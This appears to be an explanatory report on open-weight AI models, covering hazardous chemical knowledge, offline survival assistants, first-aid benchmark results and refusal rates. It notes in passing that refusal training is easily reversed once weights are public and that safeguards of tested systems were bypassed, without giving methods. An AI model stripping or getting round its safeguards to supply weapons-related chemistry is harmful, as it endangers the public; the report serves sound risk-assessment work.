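# Hazardous chemistry and survival knowledge in downloadable AI models: what they may supply, and how developers assess and limit it

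## What is a downloadable model, and why does its knowledge raise a dual-use problem?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what comes next. It stores what it has learned in its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that the developer's computers adjust during training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let people use the model, known as a closed model, only through a website, an app or a paid interface. Others publish the weights as files, producing an open-weight model that anyone can download, run on their own hardware and change. People can run the downloaded model without an internet connection or further permission from its developer.

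Models of both kinds contain a good deal of chemical, medical and practical knowledge. This knowledge could help someone with a chemical burn and no phone signal. Some of it would also help someone who wanted to make a dangerous substance, and when the model runs offline, its developer never learns which of these people was using it.

An "open-weight" model is released with less than an "open-source" one, although people often use the terms interchangeably. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, defines an open-source model as one released with its code, training process and parameters, or weights, and an open-weight model as one released with only the parameters. Few well-known releases meet the stricter standard. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, checked sixteen notable open releases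 for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The weights matter most for misuse because they are what a person needs to run the model and alter it.

### How a model comes to hold knowledge

Training starts with pretraining. The developer gathers an enormous body of text (web pages, books, scientific papers, computer code), and software splits it into tokens, fragments about the length of a short word. Given a stretch of this text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then adjusts the weights very slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. For a large model, this process repeats over trillions of tokens. The model learns facts this way, without anyone entering them by hand. It cannot reliably finish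 the sentence "the chemical symbol for gold is" unless its weights link gold to its symbol, and a model that predicts chemistry textbooks well must have learned a fair amount of chemistry.

A model stores a fact, such as the chemical symbol for gold, across many weights that also help store other things, so a developer cannot find and delete it like an entry in an encyclopedia. Facts that the training text repeats in many wordings tend to come out correctly, while rare ones may come out garbled in equally confident prose. A model can also combine information from separate documents into an answer that none of them contains, which makes it hard to work out what it can supply from a list of its training documents.

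After pretraining, a model only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, as if the text were an exam paper. In post-training, the developer turns the model into an assistant by training it further on example conversations and on ratings of its own answers, which shifts the weights towards the kind of reply that scores well. The developer also teaches the model to refuse at this stage, by including harmful requests in the training and rewarding the model for declining them.

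Refusal training mostly changes what a model does with its knowledge, so a model that declines to discuss a poison usually retains its knowledge of toxicology. Refusals therefore offer weaker protection once the weights are public. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes refusal training as "often easily reversible" by anyone who has the weights.

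Fine-tuning is one of two common ways to add to what a finished model can do. It continues the training on a smaller, specialised set of data, such as a hospital's own guidelines or conversations in a language the model handled badly. This changes the model's weights and costs far less than pretraining, so small organisations and individuals can afford it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety behaviour while fine-tuning it for something else, and standard tests often failed to flag the change.

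Retrieval gives a model information without changing its weights. A program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and gives them to the model with the question. The model can then answer from a first-aid manual that was never in its training data, and the user can check the answer against the passage. Offline survival assistants, which package a local model with stored reference works, can use this method, so what they can tell a user depends on those works as well as on the model's weights.

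### What a developer gives up by publishing the weights

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) found that an open-weight model and a closed model performed similarly on three simulated computer networks that test hacking skill. The open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, comes from Moonshot AI in Beijing, and the closed model, Claude Mythos 5, comes from the American company Anthropic. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reported that Anthropic restricts access to Mythos so that it can monitor and block dangerous requests, while Moonshot has no means of restricting how people use Kimi.

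The most obvious loss is monitoring, because a model running on a private computer sends nothing back to its developer. Every request to a closed model, by contrast, passes through the developer's service, which can screen questions and answers automatically, look for patterns across many conversations and ban accounts.

The developer also loses control over changes. When someone finds a flaw in a closed model's safeguards, the developer can retrain the model or add a filter, and every user gets the fix. The developer of an open-weight model can release a better version, but copies already downloaded stay as they were. Users can also change their copies, and some will remove the safeguards.

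The developer of a closed model can also switch it off worldwide, but no one can recall weights that thousands of people have copied and passed on. AISI therefore calls the risk from releasing a dangerous model "persistent and irreversible". Licence terms do little to make up for this. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

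The contrast between open and closed models is not absolute. Many people use open-weight models through hosted services, whose operators can watch for misuse much as a closed developer can. Closed models' safeguards can also be bypassed. AISI found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested up to late 2025, although the expert effort needed for some kinds of malicious request grew fortyfold between two models released six months apart. A closed developer can keep strengthening its safeguards after release, while the publisher of open weights has to put its own in place beforehand.

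### What open weights are good for

Many users choose open-weight models mainly for privacy. A doctor, a lawyer or a company with trade secrets can run one on their own machines, so the developer never sees their questions or documents. This also means the developer cannot spot someone using the model to plan a poisoning.

Lower cost is the easiest benefit of open models to measure. In July 2026, AISI compared open models with closed ones of similar hacking ability, using the developers' advertised prices. One long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro got less far on that test. On shorter tasks that both models in a pair always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for its closed counterpart. These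 prices are for hosted models. Someone who runs the weights at home pays for hardware and electricity, but pays the developer no per-question fee.

Researchers need a model's weights for work they can't do through an outside interface, such as studying what happens inside the model while it produces an answer. AISI says some of its own safety research is of this kind. Open weights also make it easier to check a developer's claims. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, downloaded the weights, ran them on its own cloud servers and published its findings about three weeks after the model's release.

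Independence matters most to people whom the large companies serve badly or might stop serving. A downloaded model keeps working unchanged, whereas a provider can alter or withdraw a closed one. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness and chooses examples that support it, describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The broadcaster uses a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code.

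In Mozilla's other example, cassava growers in East Africa can photograph a sick plant and learn what is wrong with it without a phone signal, because the whole model fits on the phone. Local models are also attractive in a flood, on a ship or during a long power cut because they work offline.

The monetary value of all this is hard to estimate. Özcan and colleagues, who favour tying openness to demonstrated safety, found few studies of the economic effects of open-weight models, so they inferred those effects from open-source software and open science, where the estimated gains are large. They also had limited evidence of harm. As of July 2025, they knew of no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they did not treat this as proof of safety.

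### One fact, two uses

Some household cleaners are dangerous when mixed, and their labels warn against it. Anyone who cleans a bathroom should know this, including parents, care workers and school caretakers, but a person who wanted to hurt someone could take the warning as a suggestion. Knowledge that can be used for both protection and harm is called dual-use. Rewording the warning does not solve the problem, because it must name the cleaners to keep apart to protect anyone, and an ill-intentioned reader learns the same names.

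Like the answer, the question often doesn't reveal whether the person asking intends harm. A worried parent and a would-be poisoner could type the same words. A closed service may have some context, such as the rest of the conversation or the account's history. The publisher of an open-weight model has to decide in advance how the model should treat everyone who asks, without seeing their situations.

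The decision is easy for household cleaners. The warning is already on the bottle, and the people who need it must vastly outnumber those who would abuse it, so a model that refused to give it would do more harm than good. More specialised knowledge is harder to judge because fewer people have an everyday need for it, the possible harm may be much greater, and the information may take skill to find or understand. A sensible decision then depends on how much the model adds to what a search engine or library would provide, which researchers call uplift.

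Skills, like facts, can be dual-use. AISI reported that models could write detailed laboratory instructions, suited to the reader's level of knowledge, in seconds, while a human expert would need several hours. It also reported that models had become better than human experts at working out why an experiment had failed. Both skills would help a chemistry student, but AISI took them as a sign that some of the barriers that had limited risky research to trained specialists were weakening. Most of the detailed results it published on this point were in biology, and they came mainly from the most advanced models of the time. How soon they apply to downloadable models depends on how far open models trail closed ones.

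### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models as the time between an open model's release and the earlier release of the first closed model to score as well on the same test. In December 2025 AISI used outside data to put the general gap at four to eight months. The lower figure came from an index of eight tests in mathematics, coding, reasoning and languages. The higher figure, which AISI treated as an upper bound, came from measurements of the length of tasks a model can complete by itself. AISI suggested that the figures may differ because developers trailing the leaders tune their models more heavily for well-known tests, or because open models struggle more with long tasks.

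Newer general estimates are at or below the bottom of that range. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months from January 2026 to the spring. The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at the level of the best closed model 93 days earlier. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Both calculations use publicly available models, and companies may have had stronger unreleased ones.

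Such figures may make open models look better than they are. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* sorted 17 tests by whether their questions were public. Open models lagged by roughly four to six months on the public tests and by eight to ten months on the private ones, which developers cannot train for directly.

The most careful measurements of the gap between open and closed models concern hacking. In July 2026 AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short security tasks and a set of simulated networks. It found the leading open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In December AISI reported that the gap was broadly unchanged, while open models had become more capable. Barry's estimate for Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is slightly longer and is based on GLM-5.3, a later Z.ai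 model.

None of these results measure chemistry, and AISI warned in July that its hacking results support no inference about other abilities. No published figure shows how far open models lag behind closed ones in hazardous chemical knowledge. The closest evidence is CAISI's test of GLM-5.2, which it judged equal overall to a closed model about six months older. GLM-5.2 got 91.4% right on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, while three leading closed models scored between 90.9% and 95.5%. On a private software-engineering test, it scored 41.7%, against 60.7% to 80.1% for the closed models. The gap may therefore be much smaller for textbook science than for long practical work. However, scores this close to the maximum leave little room for a difference to show, and answering exam questions is quite different from working in a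 laboratory.

All these comparisons are between the largest open models and the best closed ones, but few people could run the largest open models at home. CAISI needed data-centre chips to run GLM-5.2. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open text models in July 2025 were about 400 times the size of others, and larger models are often more capable. A model that fits on a phone or an ordinary laptop probably trails the best closed models by much more than four months.

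## How reliable is the advice of an offline survival assistant?

Most offline survival assistants run on a phone, a home computer or a hobbyist's circuit board, which limits them to small models. In the few published tests, phone-sized models gave first-aid advice that was often incomplete and sometimes dangerous. Hardly anyone has tested their advice on poisons, water or shelter.

### What the products contain

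A prominent example is Project NOMAD, a free, open-source package. Chris Sherwood, who runs Crosstalk Solutions, a YouTube channel about computer networking, started it in 2025. The software company VirtusLab quotes his reason: "When that internet connection goes away, it all goes away." By mid-November 2026, more than 43,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred the project, according to Starry Hope, a website about small computers.

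NOMAD turns a computer into a private library that any phone or laptop on the home network can open in a browser. The owner chooses its contents from Wikipedia, medical references, survival guides, repair manuals, street maps and Khan Academy school courses. The language model is optional. Project NOMAD's *Questions & Answers* page calls it "a tool, not an oracle" and advises users to treat the downloaded references as the source of truth.

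The library needs only a 2 GHz dual-core processor and 4 GB of memory, according to Starry Hope. A small model needs at least 8 GB of memory, and the project recommends 32 GB, a fast processor with good graphics and a 1 TB drive. On a cheap mini PC, a model with 8 billion parameters produces four or five tokens a second, so a 200-token answer (about 150 words) takes 40 to 50 seconds. The recommended machines would take roughly 10 to 25 seconds.

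Project NOMAD also publishes a comparison with four paid products. This is a competitor's account, but it gives an idea of the market. Three of the four run on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card.

| Product | Price | Hardware | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project NOMAD | Free | The user's own PC | Optional, size depends on the PC |
| Prepper Disk | $297, or $169 for the memory card alone | Raspberry Pi | None listed |
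| Doom Box | $699 | Raspberry Pi | 7 billion parameters |
| R.E.A.D.I. | $499 | Raspberry Pi | 7 billion parameters |
| Z3R4H | $499 | The user's own PC | Included, size not given |

NOMAD is free, but it needs a computer to run on. Starry Hope lists a $400 mini PC that suits the library and a $799 one that suits the model, so someone without a computer could pay more for NOMAD with a model than for any of the paid devices.

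NOMAD's makers intend it for people preparing for emergencies, people living off-grid in a cabin or on a boat, hobbyists who run their own models, and families or schools with poor connections. Tulane University's *AI for the End of the Internet* suggests that emergency workers also carry a model on a flash drive, because they may face questions in the field that nobody prepared for. Being able to ask such questions is the best argument for adding a model to a library. A first-aid app with fixed pages works well if the user knows which page to open, but a model can respond to a frightened person's own description of what has happened.

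### Memory and library

An assistant's advice on how long to cool a burn may come from the model's weights, from a passage the program has just retrieved from a stored library, or from both. A user can check only what comes from the library. Press coverage can blur the difference between these sources. Williams (2026), in *An AI Chatbot For The Apocalypse*, describes one free program as "trained on survival topics", but the program's own page, *Survival LLM*, lists standard models from IBM, NVIDIA and Qwen that read from a library when a question comes in.

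The programmer Simon Willison keeps a few open-weight models on a USB stick in case civilisation collapses. In Willison (2025), *How to run an LLM on your laptop*, he compares this to having "a weird, condensed, faulty version of Wikipedia". A model can be much smaller than Wikipedia itself. In NOMAD's installer, the English Wikipedia takes up 121.1 GB with images, 51.5 GB as text alone and 12.2 GB with only the opening section of each article. Survival LLM's smallest model is a 6 GB download, and a model for a phone can be under 1 GB. Willison also repeats a figure of 13.82 GB for Wikipedia's full text, which would make it smaller than some laptop models, but this is so close to the size of the opening-sections edition that it probably describes something similar.

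The model file is much smaller than the encyclopedia, even though the model learned from far more text. A trillion tokens of training text take up roughly 4,000 GB, so 6 GB of weights cannot hold a copy. Rare details, such as the right first aid for bites from one region's snakes, are lost most often, and smaller models lose more of them. Willison quotes the journalist Grace Huckins, who ran a model with 1 billion parameters on an old iPhone and found that it "hallucinates constantly", meaning it produces false statements.

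The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's *Summary of "Benchmarking Large Language Model Performance in Perioperative Crisis Responses"* reviews a test of 22 models on emergencies during surgery. The smaller models did poorly, but parameter count alone did not always predict the result. Models with extra medical training did worse than the larger models they were based on, so specialist training doesn't necessarily make up for a lack of size.

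### First aid from a phone

The most detailed evidence on a phone-sized assistant comes from *HandsOnAid*, by Salvi, Muna and Mushfique (2026). They fine-tuned Gemma 2B, an open-weight Google model with about 2 billion parameters, on about four-fifths of a collection of 5,550 first-aid questions and answers, and kept the rest for checking. Storing most of the weights in 4 bits each made the file small enough for a phone. On a Pixel 7 Pro in airplane mode, the first words appeared after about 7 seconds and the full answer after about 15.

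To test the advice, the team wrote 41 new questions with reference answers that followed the Australian and New Zealand resuscitation guidelines, and a medical professional reviewed them. Four large language models scored each of the assistant's answers from 0 to 5 without being told which version had produced it. A 5 meant complete instructions that a layperson could follow alone, and a 2 meant advice that was too general or incomplete. The team also listed twelve "safety overrides", errors so dangerous that an answer containing one could score no more than 1. Examples include advice to pull out an object embedded in a wound, give water to an unconscious person, or wait to see what happens after a life-threatening sting.

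Fine-tuning raised the average score from 1.26 to 2.34. The best version, which also retrieved one similar example from the training data for each question, averaged 2.51. At least one judge found a dangerous error in 16 of the original model's 41 answers, compared with 9 after fine-tuning and 8 in the best version. All four judges agreed on the danger in 6 of the original model's answers and in 4 from each improved version.

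Two of the worst answers concerned severe bleeding and choking. One question described a forearm wound that was still bleeding after ten minutes of firm pressure, which needs a tourniquet. The fine-tuned model's answer was to keep pressing for another 10 to 20 minutes and then repeat, with no mention of a tourniquet. For a conscious adult who was choking, its answer was to "begin CPR immediately", omitting the back blows that should come first. Both answers read like ordinary first-aid advice, so an untrained bystander would have little reason to doubt them.

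The training data may explain part of this. Salvi and colleagues found that only five of their 4,441 training answers mentioned a tourniquet, and none of the five gave the position that the guidelines require. Chest thrusts, which the guidelines recommend for choking if back blows fail, appeared once, while abdominal thrusts, which the guidelines reject, appeared 41 times. Whether some answers count as dangerous errors depends on the choice of guideline, since Red Cross courses in the United States teach abdominal thrusts, but the tourniquet answer is harder to excuse on those grounds.

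The gaps may affect people who already use such tools. Nova F-R, a free app for first aid in disasters and war zones, runs on a 986 MB model that its developers tuned on the same collection, according to its Product Hunt listing.

Salvi and colleagues also tried a safety check, in which the same small model reviewed each answer and replaced any that it labelled unsafe with a fixed message about keeping the person still and watching their breathing. The check reduced the number of answers that all four judges considered dangerous from four to two, but at least one judge still objected to nine answers, and the average score barely changed. A model that lacks the rule about tourniquets is unlikely to detect that an answer omits it.

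The scoring seems sound. All four judges gave suitable scores to 45 control answers planted among the real ones, and a medical professional who scored 40 answers without knowing their origin ranked the versions in the same order. However, 41 questions is a small test, and newer models of the same size may do better than Gemma 2B, which dates from 2024. Large online models had already done well by 2025. *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in First-Aid Scenario Recognition and Management* (West, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on five written emergencies, and the models' safety ratings were between 1.9 and 2.0 out of 2.

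### What a library adds

A better reference library is the obvious way to make up for a small model's poor memory. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pocket RAG*, built a retrieval system that fits within 2 GB of memory, which they give as Android's limit for one app. They split emergency-care manuals from the World Health Organization (WHO) into short passages. For each question, the program uses medical keywords to narrow thousands of passages to fewer than 50. It then reranks those by how closely their meaning matches the question and passes the most relevant sentences to the model.

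Three small models were tested on 200 multiple-choice questions about physical first aid, each with four possible answers. The table shows the share each model got right.

| Model | From memory | With retrieval | With retrieval and reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 80.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 77.5% | 81.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 31.0% | 60.0% | 62.5% |

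Qwen3 reached 94.5% with different software for comparing meanings. On a second set of 200 questions about psychological first aid, its score rose from 89.0% to 97.0%. The first version took 14.2 seconds to produce its first word on a high-end Samsung phone because it had to read the extra text, but the team cut this to 3.7 seconds.

Access to the manuals helps a model only if it can interpret the passages. Without them, Llama 3 scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and with them it still got more than a third of the questions wrong.

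The 94.5% accuracy and the score of 2.51 out of 5 are not directly comparable because the two tests measured different things. Multiple-choice questions include the right answer among the options. In a real emergency, the model has to produce every step unprompted, and missing steps were a large part of the problem in HandsOnAid. Kang and colleagues also drew their questions from WHO training materials and their library from WHO manuals, so the library probably contained the answers. They acknowledge that multiple choice does not capture a real emergency.

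Retrieval did less in HandsOnAid, where the only library was the flawed training data. It clearly improved four answers and clearly worsened four others, depending on whether the retrieved example followed the guidelines. When Salvi and colleagues added retrieval to the original model without fine-tuning, the number of answers with a suspected dangerous error rose from 16 to 19. (Retrieval is equally indifferent to purpose: a model whose developer filtered a hazardous subject out of its training can still use a text about it that someone supplies.)

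Survival LLM's makers tested four versions of their complete assistant, each with a model and a library. They asked each version 22 questions about blackouts and first aid and graded the answers blind, counting an answer as right if it gave the main point of official guidance. The smallest version, for computers with 16 to 31 GB of memory, got only 14 right, and many people's computers can't run a larger one. The versions for larger machines got between 19 and 21 right, but with so few questions, the differences among those versions mean little.

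### Poisoning, water, shelter and air

Wrong advice can injure people who mean no harm. Making someone vomit after they swallow drain cleaner burns the throat a second time. Boiling kills germs in water but does not remove fuel or pesticides, so advice to boil water for every kind of contamination will sometimes be dangerous. During a power cut, advice on keeping warm that omits ventilation could lead a family to burn charcoal indoors, which produces carbon monoxide, a gas they cannot smell. Someone with a working connection might check a second source or call a poison centre, but an offline user may have only the library and little time to read it.

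Survival LLM's 22-question test, run by its own makers, appears to be the only published test of an offline assistant that goes beyond first aid. No published evaluation covers such assistants' advice on making water safe, building a shelter, ventilating a room or deciding whether a wild plant is edible. Some products still offer help with these questions. For example, LastBox (2026), a competition entry that runs a small Gemma model on a Raspberry Pi, offers to identify plants through its camera.

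Researchers have studied poisoning slightly more, though mostly with large online models. Only two of the 41 questions in HandsOnAid were about it. The review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Emergency Toxicology* describes studies in which ChatGPT's explanations were often indistinguishable from those of clinical toxicologists. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a study of hospital records for poisoned patients, ChatGPT scored significantly lower than both doctors and the Chinese model DeepSeek on cases involving pesticides and biological toxins. A phone-sized model answering from memory is unlikely to be dependable on poisons that a large model handles poorly.

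In July 2026, two hikers in Poland needed a helicopter rescue after ChatGPT directed them onto a mountain traverse beyond their skills (Mehrotra, 2026, *ChatGPT’s hiking advice left two hikers stranded on a mountain in Poland*). *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry* (Peterson, 2026) links chatbots to wilderness rescues more generally. These cases involved online services, and they don't show how often such advice goes wrong.

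Offline assistants also lack current information, whatever the size of the model. In *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, Fadurudeen (2026) replayed real US weather alerts through a preparedness assistant built on Claude. Without access to the alerts, the assistant implied that conditions were calm in 26 of 69 cases where a warning was in force. With the same instructions and the alerts supplied, it never did. Fadurudeen also told the model to disclose that it had no access to alerts, but 31 of the 69 answers were still falsely reassuring. An offline assistant has no access to an alert unless someone types it in, and a disclaimer may protect users less than developers expect.

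## What hazardous information might a model supply, and how often does it?

A survival assistant can harm its owner by getting first aid wrong, but with hazardous chemistry the worry is that a model will give a correct answer to someone who wants to hurt people. That risk depends on what models know and what they will share, which researchers usually test separately. Open-weight models do well on quizzes about dangerous chemicals. In a June 2026 audit of 22 models, most also gave practical help with most of the controlled or toxic compounds on the auditors' list. But the quizzes don't test whether anyone could carry out a plan, and the audit drew on a collection made up mostly of medicines and recreational drugs.

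### Four kinds of request

*ChemGuard-MS* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts chemical requests into four classes, based on whether the substance is on a list of dangerous chemicals and what the person wants to do with it. The table applies these classes to chlorine, which water companies use to disinfect drinking water and armies used as a poison gas in the First World War.

| Class | What the person wants | Example with chlorine |
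|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Facts about a substance, such as its properties, effects or legal status | What chlorine does to the lungs |
| Protective | Ways to avoid or reduce harm | What to do about a leak at a swimming pool |
| Transformative | Help with making or altering a substance | How to produce chlorine |
| Acquisition | Help with obtaining a substance | Where to buy chlorine for a pool |

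Shao and colleagues treat descriptive and protective requests as normal use, however dangerous the compound. They call transformative and acquisition requests operational.

All four requests in the table name chlorine, so the substance alone can't distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones. A model that refused to discuss chlorine couldn't help a lifeguard who smells gas in the pump room. The class of request isn't enough either, because a student asking how to make aspirin (a transformative request) and a pool owner comparing prices (an acquisition request) are both harmless. The danger comes from particular combinations of compound and action, so the screening system that Shao and colleagues propose checks both.

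Some chemicals also sound more harmless than they are. Precursors are the starting materials for drugs or weapons, and many have ordinary industrial uses. In a small follow-up, Shao and colleagues asked eight models about four compounds that appear on official precursor lists. When asked only what the compound was, the models mentioned that it was a precursor in just 4 of 64 answers. When asked directly about precursor status, they called it a precursor in 44 of 64 answers, but only 7 answers cited rules that applied to it. Models' answers about which substances are controlled are therefore a poor basis for deciding what to refuse.

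Sorting requests by action can also go wrong. The screening system wrongly held back only two kinds of descriptive request: requests to explain the fields on a form for obtaining a sample, and requests to tidy up an existing summary of a compound. Both contain words associated with making or buying a substance, although the person only wants help with the document.

The four classes also don't clearly cover releasing a substance where it will hurt people, though the transformative and acquisition classes cover making and obtaining it. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) lists release as one of six stages on the path to a biological attack: having the idea, designing the agent, acquiring materials, building, releasing and amplifying the effect. The gap matters for household and garden products because someone who already owns one doesn't need to ask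 how to make it or where to buy it.

### Where survival advice becomes weapons-related

The classes come from work on controlled drugs and toxic chemicals, but they also fit survival-guide subjects. The next table applies them to four of these subjects and marks where guidance would become weapons-related.

| Subject | Descriptive and protective | Ordinary making or obtaining | Weapons-related |
|---|---|---|---|
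| Sheltering from a chemical release | Recognising exposure, choosing a room, washing afterwards | Buying a suitable mask | Producing or spreading a toxic substance, or defeating people's protection against it |
| Fuel storage | Why vapour catches fire, which containers are safe, ventilation | Buying fuel within legal limits, adding a commercial stabiliser | Turning fuel into an incendiary or explosive device |
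| Hunting | Safe handling, hunting seasons, lead fragments in meat | Buying a rifle and ammunition under licence | Making explosives or poisons, or planning to attack people |
| Pest control | How a bait works, keeping it away from children, first aid | Buying an approved product, diluting it as the label directs | Making or concentrating a poison, or exposing people to one |

Everything in the second column belongs in a survival guide. Some of it, like the warning on household cleaners, is dual-use, but emergency services publish sheltering advice anyway because people need it before an accident happens.

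A survival assistant differs most from an ordinary chatbot in the third column. People far from a shop have more reason to ask how to make or alter things, such as soap, preserved food or safe drinking water, so a transformative request is weaker evidence of bad intent on a remote farm than elsewhere. A filter that blocked every question about making something would disable much of the product.

Guidance becomes weapons-related when it would help someone produce a harmful substance, make it more potent, get around the controls on buying it or expose people to it. Because hunting already involves a weapon, questions about it count as weapons-related only when they concern explosives, poisons or human targets. A question about a licensed rifle for deer is ordinary.

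Some requests are hard to judge. A farmer may need to know about a fumigant that only licensed operators can buy, and some countries let hunters load their own cartridges. The decision often depends on how much detail the request calls for. Anyone can use information about the law, the main dangers and the need for a licence, but a working procedure is useful mainly to someone about to carry it out. The level of detail also matters for the most dangerous substances. Textbooks explain that nerve agents block an enzyme the nervous system needs. Doctors rely on this knowledge to treat victims, but it doesn't tell anyone how to make a nerve agent.

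### What models know about hazardous chemistry

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark is a common test of hazardous knowledge. Its chemistry part has 408 multiple-choice questions about how someone might obtain and use chemical weapons or explosives. The benchmark is a proxy because its makers removed the most sensitive material before publishing it and kept questions about knowledge that tends to accompany hazardous knowledge. A model that can answer them probably also knows some of the removed material.

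ChemBench is a broader chemistry exam with more than 2,700 questions, including 675 multiple-choice questions on toxicity and chemical safety. Shanghai AI Lab counts a high score on those 675 as a sign of greater risk, although the same knowledge would make a model more useful to a poison centre.

The laboratory ran both tests on 18 models in the summer of 2025. The table gives the results for eight of the thirteen open-weight models. The scores for the two Qwen 3 models are from runs with step-by-step reasoning switched on.

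| Open-weight model | Parameters | WMDP chemistry | ChemBench toxicity and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 685 billion | 78.9% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 685 billion | 77.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 69.4% | 40.1% |
| Qwen 3 | 32 billion | 67.2% | 44.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 24 billion | 65.0% | 36.1% |
| Qwen 3 | 8 billion | 61.8% | 38.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 53.7% | 30.0% |
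| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 53.2% | 33.0% |

On WMDP chemistry, the best open model scored half a percentage point below the best closed one, which scored 79.4%. The other closed models scored between 64.7% and 75.3%, within the range of the open models. Larger models generally did better, but even those with 7 or 8 billion parameters, about the size used in some paid survival devices, answered more than half the questions correctly.

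Each WMDP question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. If a model can reliably answer a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. On that simple assumption, a model that scored 53.2% could reliably answer about 38% of the questions, and one that scored 78.9% could answer about 72%. The gap between the small and large models is therefore wider than the gap in their raw scores.

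Every model beat the human baseline of 43.3%, and Shanghai AI Lab concluded that hazardous chemical knowledge "could be readily accessible" in current models. But the baseline is weak, because it comes from two experts who worked without reference materials. By the same formula, they knew only about 24% of the answers. They may not have known much about weapons outside their own specialities, and a chemist with a library would surely do better.

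Scores on the toxicity and safety questions were much lower. The DeepSeek model that scored 78.9% on WMDP chemistry answered fewer than half of these questions correctly. The two tests may differ in difficulty, so this doesn't prove that models contain more information about weapons than about safety. Still, a good WMDP score is no reason to trust a model's advice on handling a chemical spill.

Newer results look similar. The February 2026 edition of the laboratory's report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), still lists chemical knowledge among the risks to test. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied the company's first open-weight model in November, gives WMDP chemistry scores of 58.6% to 78.2% for current open models. Amazon's closed Nova 2.0 Lite scored 71%, up from 63% and 66% for two earlier Nova models, according to *Evaluating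 Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026).

The best open score was almost the same in November 2026 as in July 2025, but the models' knowledge may still have changed. Reflection AI based its scores on the probability that a model assigns to each option, while Shanghai AI Lab had its models write out an answer, and the two methods can give the same model different scores.

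AISI's private chemistry test has more than 280 open-ended questions on experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general chemistry. People with PhDs or equivalent experience averaged 48%. In December 2025, AISI reported that the best models had long since passed the experts on its matching biology test, scoring about 60% above the human baseline, and that chemistry was "quickly catching up". The test measures general research skill rather than knowledge of weapons, and AISI published the trend but not scores for individual open models.

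### What a multiple-choice score cannot show

A multiple-choice score shows only that a model can pick the right answer from a list. Someone planning to make a dangerous substance would need the model to produce every step without a list to choose from, which is harder, as it is with first aid.

A model that can state facts about a process may not be able to guide someone through it. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that the WMDP benchmark mainly measures knowledge rather than "procedural competence", and that the real risk is a model that condenses expertise, speeds up trial and error and makes synthesis easier. A person following a procedure also needs materials, equipment, practice and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong. The chemistry tests in Shanghai AI Lab's scheme mainly cover the early stages of having an idea and designing a chemical agent, and largely omit the later,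 more practical ones.

Scores can also understate a model's capability. The laboratory asked its questions plainly and did not try to draw out the models' best performance, as a determined person might. Reflection AI says its own multiple-choice biology tests count any response without the right answer as wrong, so a model that refuses a question loses the mark. A low score on such a test may reflect refusals rather than a lack of knowledge.

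WMDP has also been public since 2024, so, as with other public tests, some models may have memorised answers without knowing more about chemistry.

A high score is therefore best treated as a reason to test further. Shanghai AI Lab itself notes that GPT-4 answered 60% to 75% of WMDP questions correctly, while studies of several models found that using them gave no significant advantage over using the internet alone.

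### Knowledge and willingness

How much a model knows is largely separate from how often it refuses to answer. Shanghai AI Lab measured refusals with two further sets of chemistry questions. One has 454 questions from SciKnowEval that the lab describes as harmful, and the other has 600 prompts from SOSBench that are built around an American standard for labelling hazardous materials. The open models refused between 1.3% and 92.7% of the SciKnowEval questions and between 31.1% and 81.3% of the SOSBench prompts.

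A model's chemistry knowledge has little to do with how often it refuses questions. Two small models scored almost the same on WMDP chemistry, 53.2% and 53.7%, but one refused 92.7% of the SciKnowEval questions and the other refused 4.4%, evidently because their developers made different choices in post-training.

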